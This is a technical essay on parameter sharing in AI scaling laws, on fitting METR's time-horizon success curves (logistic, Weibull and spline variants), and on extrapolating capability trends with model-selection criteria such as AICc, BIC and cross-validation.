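For both flexible formulas, sharing the size exponent slightly improves AICc and BIC, as well as predictions from fits that omit the longest runs at all three sizes. The choice of formula matters far more. The Chinchilla law has the fewest parameters, but its AICc and BIC are more than 200 points worse because its residuals follow a clear U-shape.

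Sharing had mixed effects on predictions for an omitted network size. It cut Skaling's error to a third but more than doubled the additive formula's. Almost all of Skaling's improvement came from predicting down to the smallest networks, where the error fell from 256 to 36. Predicting up to the largest networks is closer to what a forecaster does, and sharing raised the error there from 87 to 91 for Skaling and from 4.5 to 31 for the additive formula. The study includes the caveat that its choice is not evidence that the shared form is uniquely correct. Its results support sharing as a precaution when there are only three sizes, but do not establish that the four optimisers have the same size exponent.

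### Sharing across benchmarks

Refitting a scaling law for every combination of model family and benchmark adds free parameters quickly, but it can work if each combination has enough measurements. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a six-parameter law for each combination of family, benchmark and method of giving hints. It tests each system with different amounts of help, which provides 42 to 102 measurements per fit from a few systems. The average forecast for the largest system beat the baseline in 17 of 19 cases. However, results from one system with different hints are not independent, so 100 of them carry less information than results from 100 systems.

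Other researchers share parameters across families and benchmarks instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did so in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which uses published scores of existing systems in place of new training runs. They assume that a few underlying capabilities account for the scores on all benchmarks. In simplified form, the law has two steps:

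capability = ν + θ·log(computing power)

score = σ(c + w·capability)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between its limits. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns computing power into capability. Each benchmark has its own c and w, which are the same for every family. One family can therefore be more efficient than another, but two systems with the same capabilities must have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if they come from different families.

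*Sloth* (2024), by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, shares more parameters across families. It also assumes a few underlying skills, but models them as depending separately on network size and data. The effects of size and data on each skill are the same for all families, and only the starting level in each skill differs by family. With ten families and 12 benchmarks, fitting a separate curve to each of the 120 combinations takes 480 parameters if each curve has a level and three slopes, for size, data and their interaction. Sloth with three skills needs 75, not counting redundant parameters or those that set the shape of the S-curve.

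An eleventh family would add 48 parameters to the separate fits but only three to Sloth. Testing one small system from that family on all 12 benchmarks gives 12 scores from which to estimate those three, so Sloth can forecast the family's larger systems from a single member. The forecast will be wrong if the new family benefits more or less than the others from additional size or data. Observational scaling laws can represent such differences through θ, and Choshen and colleagues' results on the loss suggest that they occur.

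In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly improved methods have reduced the computing power needed for a given performance. They extended the Chinchilla law so that a network's effective size and effective amount of data grow with the year of publication, and fitted it to results on three collections of text. Their preferred version refits the coefficients A and B for each collection, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but shares the exponents and the rates of progress across all three. They estimated that the computing power needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

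That version was chosen from many specifications by cross-validation, so its score is slightly optimistic. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the assumption that all collections share one rate. If newer methods help more on one collection than on another, the shared rate is only an average, and its uncertainty interval does not account for the differences between collections.

The Epoch Capabilities Index divides its parameters in another way. In the version that Ho, Denain and colleagues published, the expected score of system i on benchmark j is

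score = σ(αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ))

C is the system's capability, shared across all benchmarks, while D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, shared across all systems. The index does not include network size or computing power, so it requires no assumptions about model families. A new system adds one parameter and a new benchmark adds two. The index can therefore compare systems evaluated on different benchmarks, provided other systems have been evaluated on both.

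Fitting a separate slope for each of the 38 benchmarks takes 37 more parameters than sharing one slope. With 1,324 scores and independent Gaussian errors, the separate slopes need to reduce the residual variance by a factor of only 1.06 to be preferred under AIC, 1.09 under AICc and 1.22 under BIC. METR faces a similar choice with the slopes of its success curves, but with far fewer systems. Using a single capability value for each system across all benchmarks is a much stronger assumption than sharing slopes. If two systems have different strengths, the index averages each system's strengths, and its trend over time, including any change of pace, describes that average.

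### When to refit

Refitting is right when groups differ and each has enough data to measure the difference. For a single parameter, the error from using a well-determined shared value is the difference between that value and the group's true one. Refitting replaces this with an error that is typically about the size of the standard error of the group's own estimate. If a family's exponent differs from the shared value by 0.05, refitting reduces the expected squared error only if the standard error of the family's own estimate is below 0.05.

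The spread of exponents fitted separately to each model family or benchmark includes estimation error as well as real differences. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.07 and a typical standard error of 0.05, the true exponents have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, the square root of 0.07² − 0.05². If the standard deviation of the estimates is no larger than their typical standard error, they provide no evidence that the true exponents differ.

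Refitting is easier to justify when each group has more systems. With eight systems in each of the ten families, separate exponents must reduce the residual variance by a factor of 9.1 for AICc to favor them, but with 20 systems per family the factor is only 1.3. The systems also have to vary in the relevant input, because an exponent for size cannot be estimated from networks that are all the same size, even if their amounts of training data differ.

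Separate fits also can't forecast results for a family that does not exist yet, which forecasters often need to do. A shared exponent provides a forecast, but understates its uncertainty if families differ. Partial pooling includes that variation in the forecast. If exponents average 0.35 across families with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of new families should have exponents between 0.25 and 0.45. Making a network 100 times as large would then shrink the gap above the floor by a factor of 3 to 8.

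## Separate or shared slopes in METR's success curves

METR derives each AI system's time horizon from a curve with two free parameters, the horizon itself and a slope, and refits both for every system. The slope could instead take a single value for all systems, because they all attempt the same tasks. The choice between separate and shared slopes matters most for the strongest systems. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's method gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours, while a shared slope gives a little over 8 hours.

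### From task results to a time horizon

The 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite fall into 79 families of similar tasks. METR measures a task's length, t, by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. About 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI system attempts each task typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

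METR assumes that a system's chance of success, p, depends on task length through an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of zero, the system would do equally well at every length, and with a very steep slope, it would succeed at nearly all tasks shorter than h and fail at nearly all longer ones.

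The fit chooses the h and β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w·[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four tasks. The sum includes only one system's results, so 20 systems require 20 separate fits and 40 free parameters.

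METR estimates uncertainty by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Thomas Kwa of METR, 2026) cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### What the slope changes

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

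80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly this ratio in Kwa and colleagues' original results, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the ratio is a tenth. The slope and the 50% horizon together determine the 80% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement of a system's reliability. Kwa points out that doing better on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon, because extra successes on hard tasks flatten the whole curve.

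An error in the slope also shifts the estimated 50% horizon when most of the informative tasks are on one side of that horizon. Suppose the results show that a strong system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, but the suite has few tasks long enough that it usually fails. A slope of 0.8 then puts its 50% horizon at 5.7 hours, and a slope of 0.6 puts it at 10.1 hours. For a weak system that succeeds at 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope lowers the horizon from 11 minutes to 6.

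Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the strong system in this example. When METR measured it, no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so few results constrained the far end of its curve. METR has since added tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Very short tasks have an outsized effect on the slope. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted probability of success was 99.9%, but by only 3.0 if it was 95%. The fit can reduce this penalty by making the whole curve shallower.

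Alexander Barry of METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, demonstrated the effect by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

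### The curves that Barry compared

Barry tried several remedies. One fitted a single slope to all the systems and let only h vary. Another multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task kept a small chance of failure. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches certainty more slowly, or minimised squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less than the likelihood does. Barry also tried four methods that assume no formula for the curve, including local regression and a monotone spline, which is a smooth, never-rising curve made of joined polynomial pieces.

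For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of about 2. Estimates for most other systems were less sensitive to the choice of method. The alternative methods generally lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems and raised their 80% horizons, as one would expect if METR's fitted slopes are too shallow.

To compare predictions, Barry used leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each pairing of a system and a task family, Barry refit the curve without that system's attempts at that family, then predicted them. Leaving out one task at a time would make the test too easy, because a nearly identical task from the same family could remain in the fit. The shared slope scored best on both squared error and the likelihood-based measure. Barry concluded that the noise added by estimating a slope for each system outweighs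 the benefit.

The shared slope had one advantage in this test, because other systems' attempts at the omitted family stayed in the data and could influence the shared slope but not a separate one. The effect is probably slight, since so many tasks and systems determine the shared slope.

Cross-validation error also changes little when the estimated horizon changes. Local regression, the Weibull curve and several versions of METR's separate logistic fits had similar errors, although their horizons for the strongest systems differed. Cross-validation measures prediction error across the whole suite, whereas a strong system's 50% horizon depends mainly on the few tasks near the suite's upper end.

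Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. To correct for these errors, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. Most of the uncorrected values are derived from the percentage changes Barry reports.

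| Curve | 50% horizon | Corrected for noise | 80% horizon | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Logistic, separate slopes, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Weibull, separate shapes | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

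The ratios of the horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 when METR fits it separately, and about 0.84 when all systems share one slope. Correcting for noise cuts the 50% horizon by more than a third under each separate fit but by only 6% under the shared slope, which brings the four estimates much closer together. This gives some support to the shared slope, but the correction is an uncertain extrapolation. In Barry's simulations, doubling the noise could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%.

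The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Pulling slopes towards zero or towards their average

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fits also contained a regularisation mistake. The software maximised 10 times the log-likelihood minus a penalty of β², which pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible and reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

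Such a penalty can improve predictions if it pulls the slope toward a sensible value, but zero is a poor choice here. A slope of zero would mean that a system's success doesn't depend on task length, and every measured system does worse on longer tasks.

The average slope of the other systems is a more plausible target than zero. Suppose the strong system that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks has a slope of 0.6 based on its own results, while the average is 0.84. Moving its slope by 0.05 towards the average lowers the 50% horizon from 10.1 hours to 8.4, whereas moving it by 0.05 towards zero raises the horizon to 12.4 hours.

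Barry tried partial pooling, which pulls the slopes towards their average, and found that held-out predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. In the limit, all systems share one slope, so fitting 20 systems takes 21 free parameters instead of the 40 needed with separate slopes.

The result shows only that the suite cannot measure differences between the slopes well enough for separate estimates to help, so the true slopes may still be different. The fitted slopes also depend on the tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports fitted slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 systems on METR's first suite but for only 1 of 20 on its second, although the two sets of systems also differ.

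With a shared slope, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 19% at a slope of 0.84. A model with a shared slope therefore could not represent a new system that was unusually reliable on short tasks for its 50% horizon.

### A shared bend

Nguyen and Fithian tested the shared slope again in their October 2026 reanalysis, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used five-fold cross-validation and left out whole task families, which corrects a small weakness in Barry's test because no system's results on the omitted families could influence the fit.

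Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods on 12 scores, made by combining four measures of error with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the measures assess the whole success curve, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons more directly. The 50% measure, for example, penalises a horizon for each failure on a shorter task and each success on a longer one. The shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 scores; the exception was the 50% horizon measure with every task weighted equally. They report this count but not the margins.

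They then made the shared curve more flexible:

log(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j, the only parameter that differs between systems, and f is a monotone spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. In METR's logistic curve, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take a human 5 minutes and 20 minutes are about equally hard for an AI system. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

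A second version, called Model 2, adds random variation in difficulty between tasks and between task families, and accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts at the same task. Under the shared-slope curve, about 60% of system-task pairs would have the same outcome on every attempt if attempts were independent, but 83% do. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, so Model 2 gives less weight to pairs with many attempts.

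Both versions had better point estimates than the shared slope on all 12 scores. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because the scores all use the same results and partly measure the same thing. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For most individual systems, the 95% interval for Model 2's gain includes zero, so the case for the bend depends on combining the systems.

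The improvement also comes largely from systems in the middle of the range, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their results depend heavily on the flat region, and some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three shared curves nearly coincide, so the spline does little to determine how long their horizons are.

One result suggests that METR's published horizons may measure ability better than they measure time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2 to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Model 2's own time horizons did. A straight line fitted to a curved relation can still rank and space the systems well, because each system's ability depends on all of its results. But converting an ability into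 minutes requires the curve to be accurate at that point.

### Why a spline might work only when shared

Barry's comparison had also included a monotone spline, fitted separately to each system, and it did not beat the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the systems did not share a spline. This is plausible because if a bend takes four more parameters than a straight line, sharing it across 26 systems adds four parameters, while fitting it separately to each adds 104. The flat region also seems to be a property of the tasks, which are the same for every system, so results from all 26 systems help to locate it.

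However, the two splines also differed in other ways. Barry used 15 knots, the points where the polynomial pieces join, and minimised squared error. Nguyen and Fithian used four interior knots and maximised a likelihood. The additional knots may have caused some of Barry's overfitting. Fitting the four-knot spline separately to each system would isolate the effect of sharing, but neither study reports doing this.

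The evidence for a shared slope is stronger, because two different cross-validation schemes favoured it. Together with the spline results, it suggests testing a new parameter with one value for all systems first, and refitting it for each system only if that improves held-out predictions further. In January 2026 Kwa had already recommended a monotone spline for anyone measuring higher success rates, but judged that METR had too few tasks for more than a couple of extra parameters. That limit is much less restrictive when all systems share the extra parameters.

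### Ord's constant hazard and Hamilton's Weibull curve

A curve can also have fewer parameters than METR's. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one with a single free parameter per system:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The formula comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, however much of the task it has already completed. The horizon h is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system that succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 49% of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this pattern arises because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task.

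If the hazard rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon is 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Judging from plots, he thought the constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some systems and worse for others. He did not test this formally and said that someone should.

Another simple curve predicts the ratio of 0.25. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a contest between the system and the task, like a chess game between two rated players. In its standard form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at 1. This curve also has one free parameter per system and, according to the post, explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

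Gus Hamilton then fitted the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets the length of task a system can manage, and the shape k sets how the hazard varies. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, while a k below 1 gives a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. The Weibull curve can never fit worse than Ord's, because Ord's is a special case of it, as he acknowledged in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every system.

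Hamilton's comparison of the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve was much closer. Both curves have two parameters per system, so their BIC scores differ only because of fit. BIC favoured the two curves for seven systems each, and the logistic curve did slightly better overall. In Barry's cross-validation, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's logistic fits with separate slopes but worse than those with a shared slope.

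Even if k = 1 is rejected, all systems could share a single k. This would add one parameter to the constant-hazard curve, instead of one per system. According to Ord, the fitted values of k are mostly close to 0.6 and have changed little as systems improved. Barry's comparison does not include a shared k, but the success of the shared logistic slope makes it an obvious candidate to test.

The curves differ most at very high success rates. In the table, the 50% horizon is ten hours and the logistic slope is 0.83, which makes the logistic curve as steep at ten hours as a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

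| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.83 | 1 hour 53 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |

Here the logistic curve with a slope of 0.83 gives a 99% horizon nearly five times as long as the Weibull curve. Ord cites a 20-fold difference between the two kinds of curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but accepts that the data do not favour it. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite contains.

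### What a shape below 1 means

A fitted k below 1 can result from mixing easier and harder tasks, even if AI systems do not become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose a system has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks overall. A constant hazard for the whole suite would then predict 30% success at two hours, but the actual figure is 38%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easier half. The suite's hazard therefore appears to fall even though the hazard on each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

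The same effect complicates comparisons with humans. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for humans, which could mean that people recover better from their mistakes. But METR's human curve combines people of different abilities, while each AI system has its own curve. Ord noted that combining people can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant for each person.

Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is always compatible with constant hazards that differ between tasks, and also with hazards that rise within each task. No amount of data on single attempts can distinguish these explanations, but repeated attempts at the same task can, under further assumptions. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. In the example with two half-lives, both chances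 are 38%. The chance that both one-hour attempts succeed is lower than the chance of success on the two-hour task if the hazard falls within each task, and higher if it rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no system whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. On the first suite, the intervals for all five frontier systems indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. On the second suite, five frontier systems allowed that comparison, and the intervals for three of them indicated a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks with measured human times, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for none of ten systems.

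These results depend on the assumption that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which we cannot confirm from the data. They also depend on treating a long task as a continued short one. If difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human time, the same pattern could appear without any change in the hazard during a task. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated attempts at shorter and longer versions of the same task.

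## Exponential, faster-than-exponential or broken trends over time

Forecasting future time horizons from those of existing AI systems requires choosing a curve to extrapolate. The usual candidates have two to four free parameters. They nearly coincide over the years already measured, but some reach a given horizon years before others.

### Shapes and their parameter counts

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the time horizons of systems released between 2019 and 2025: a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues did not fit more flexible curves because, with only 12 frontier systems and such a close fit from two parameters, they thought extra parameters were more likely to overfit than to give accurate predictions.

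A high R² is weak evidence against a bend in a trend. If releases are evenly spaced, there is no noise, and the slope doubles at some point, a single straight line fitted to the data still has an R² of at least 0.97, wherever the change occurs.

One curve that Kwa and colleagues considered but left unfitted was a double exponential:

log h = a + b·exp(c·(date + d))

When c is close to zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential. It has four constants but only three free parameters, because a change in d can be offset by rescaling b. Moving d by a year multiplies the last term by e^c, and dividing b by e^c cancels the change. The correct count matters in a short series. With 12 systems, the formula must improve on a straight line's fit by a factor of 1.48 to have a lower AICc, but counting the fourth constant would raise that factor to 2.5.

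Early data cannot determine the ceiling at which a logistic curve levels off. While horizons are far below the ceiling, doubling it and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that part of the curve almost unchanged. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves, although other forecasters do fit them to AI trends.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests most of the other trend shapes in use. In the table, t is the release date and y is either the logarithm of the horizon or a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

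| Shape of y | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4, or 3 if the analyst sets t₀ |
| Saturating curve | A floor, a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness | 4 |
| Line with one break | a + bt + c·max(0, t − t₀) | 4 |
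| Two separate lines | a₁ + b₁t and a₂ + b₂t | 4, plus a rule for dividing the systems |

If y is the log of the horizon, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the next five shapes all allow faster growth. The "exponential" row is then the double exponential without its redundant constant.

### Moss's re-analysis

METR fits the horizons first and the trend afterwards. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits both at once in a Bayesian model, using results from METR's January 2026 suite for systems up to GPT-5.2. In the model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of human time and a random part, because some tasks are unusually hard or easy for their length. An AI system's ability is the sum of a trend over time and a random part.

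Moss tried four trends while keeping the rest of the model the same: a straight line (two parameters), a quadratic (three), a power law (three) and a saturating curve (four). Their ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally well calibrated. A gap of 6 corresponds to 12 points of AIC, but it is summed over a very large number of attempts, and Moss treats the four trends as fitting equally well.

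Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The 125-year mark comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which associates it with an automated coder.

| Trend | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
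| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either mark. The straight line and the quadratic give mean dates that are 10 months apart at the first mark and 31 months apart at the second. Reaching the second mark, 125 years, also requires extrapolating more than 15 doublings beyond METR's record, which itself covers about 13 doublings, from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

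Each interval is calculated as if its own shape were correct, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which shape is correct. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exactly known.

The fitted power law could have bent either way but bent upwards, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. When Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, because the existing horizons contain almost no information about it.

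The choice of shape also affects the forecast more than the definition of the 80% horizon does. The horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate. Switching from the average-difficulty definition to the random-task one delays the date when the horizon reaches 125 years by 20 months for the straight line and 10 months for the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line delays it by 34 months under the average-difficulty definition and 44 months under the random-task one. Moss originally described METR's figures as average-difficulty horizons, but withdrew this after Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curves to all tasks of each length, which brings the figures closer to random-task horizons.

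### What leave-one-out leaves out

An ELPD-LOO score depends on what the analyst leaves out each time, which Moss does not state. With a model like this one, analysts usually leave out a single result, either one attempt or one system's record on one task. This hardly tests the trend, because the system's other results still determine its estimated ability.

Suppose a system's own results determine its horizon with a standard error of 0.2 doublings, and systems scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The trend then gets only 14% of the weight in estimating that system's ability, so if two trend curves differ by one doubling at its release date, its estimated horizon changes by 0.14 doublings. With a success curve as shallow as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, that shift changes the predicted chance of success on a task at the system's 50% horizon by about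 1.4 percentage points.

If the analyst leaves out all of the system's results, they can predict its ability only from the trend, and the same difference between curves changes the prediction by about 10 points. Leaving out whole systems would therefore be a much more sensitive test of the trend. It would also need more computation, because removing a system changes the fit too much for the usual single-fit shortcut to be reliable.

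Even this would mostly test interpolation. A forecaster would learn more by leaving out all systems after a certain date and predicting them. Barry's cross-validation for METR doesn't test this kind of prediction, because it did not involve a trend.

An exchange below Moss's post gives another reason to doubt the near-tie. Kwa pointed out that METR has data going back to 2019 and expected most of the alternative shapes to fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. When Moss refitted all four shapes to the merged data, the largest gap shrank to about 3 points. Yet the systems before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink, which Moss says is hard to fit with a single smooth trend. A quadratic can follow such a kink more closely than a straight line can, so a score sensitive to the trend should separate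 the shapes further.

### The start date

Analysts who prefer a straight line still have to choose where it begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting years on both the old and new task suites. The last column shows a 320-minute horizon projected two years forward at the new suite's rate.

| Systems released since | Old suite | New suite | Horizon after two years |
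|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 254 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1,570 hours |

The start date changes the forecast 22-fold, from less than two working weeks to more than nine working months. Uncertainty within a single fit is much smaller. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 124 to 604 hours after two years, a fivefold range.

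All three lines have two free parameters, so AIC penalizes them equally. Their AIC values also cannot be compared, because each start date uses different points and AIC values are comparable only between curves fitted to the same points. For a fair comparison, an analyst has to model the whole record. A line fitted only to systems since 2024 then becomes the second part of a broken trend, which also needs parameters for the earlier years and for the date of the change.

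Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their original paper. Their first measurements covered only systems from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 systems alone gave about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so they created a set of very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and its successors. Extrapolating the longer record gave a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. Extrapolating the trend since 2024, which was based on seven systems, gave 2027 or even late 2026.

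Kwa and colleagues left open whether the faster pace was real. OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), but a single system can be above it by chance. They called for a formal change-point analysis if the faster growth continued.

### Dating the break

Epoch AI has since estimated, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the increase at about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. The analysis extends the index back to December 2021, but Epoch AI advises caution about values from before 2023, which make up a large part of the slower period.

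Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a piecewise fit to the same data that puts the change earlier, in February or March 2024. A data-science student who replied to Moss's post fitted a broken line to the data and also found a break in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14 on the model's ability scale.

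The student compared the broken line with a straight one by stacking, which chooses the weighted mixture of models that best predicts left-out results. The broken line received 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, so the student described this as a lean towards the break. This is an informal forum result, and if the student also left out one result at a time, it has the same weakness as Moss's scores.

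The date of the break affects which explanations are plausible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. A break in October fits the idea that these systems caused the acceleration, but a break in February or March is too early for them to have caused it. Also, according to the forum post, several systems without this kind of reasoning are already on the faster trend.

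Revising the task suite can also make a break in the trend look sharper. On METR's old suite, the versions of GPT-4 released in March and November 2023 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, an increase of more than half. On the new suite, the same models have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the trend looks almost flat in 2023 and any acceleration in 2024 looks larger.

### Why a searched-for date costs more

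AIC's penalty of 4 for a break is too small if the analyst searched for the break date. When the true trend has no break, the data contain no information about a break date, so the search picks the date where the noise looks most like a bend.

Suppose releases are evenly spaced, the noise variance is known, and the search for a break covers the middle 80% of the period. If the analyst fixes the break date in advance, fitting a change in slope to pure noise lowers the residual sum of squares by one noise variance on average, as any ordinary parameter would. Searching for the date raises the average reduction to about 2.5 noise variances. The date and slope change together count as about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, so their AIC penalty should be about 5.

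The error is larger if the analyst picks the date by looking at the plot and counts only the new slope as a parameter. AIC then favours a needless break in nearly half of all samples, compared with 16% for an ordinary parameter. After such a search, a significance test at the 5% level must require the residual sum of squares to fall by about 6.7 noise variances, instead of the usual 3.8. If the level can also jump at the break, the search can fit more of the noise, and the threshold must be higher still.

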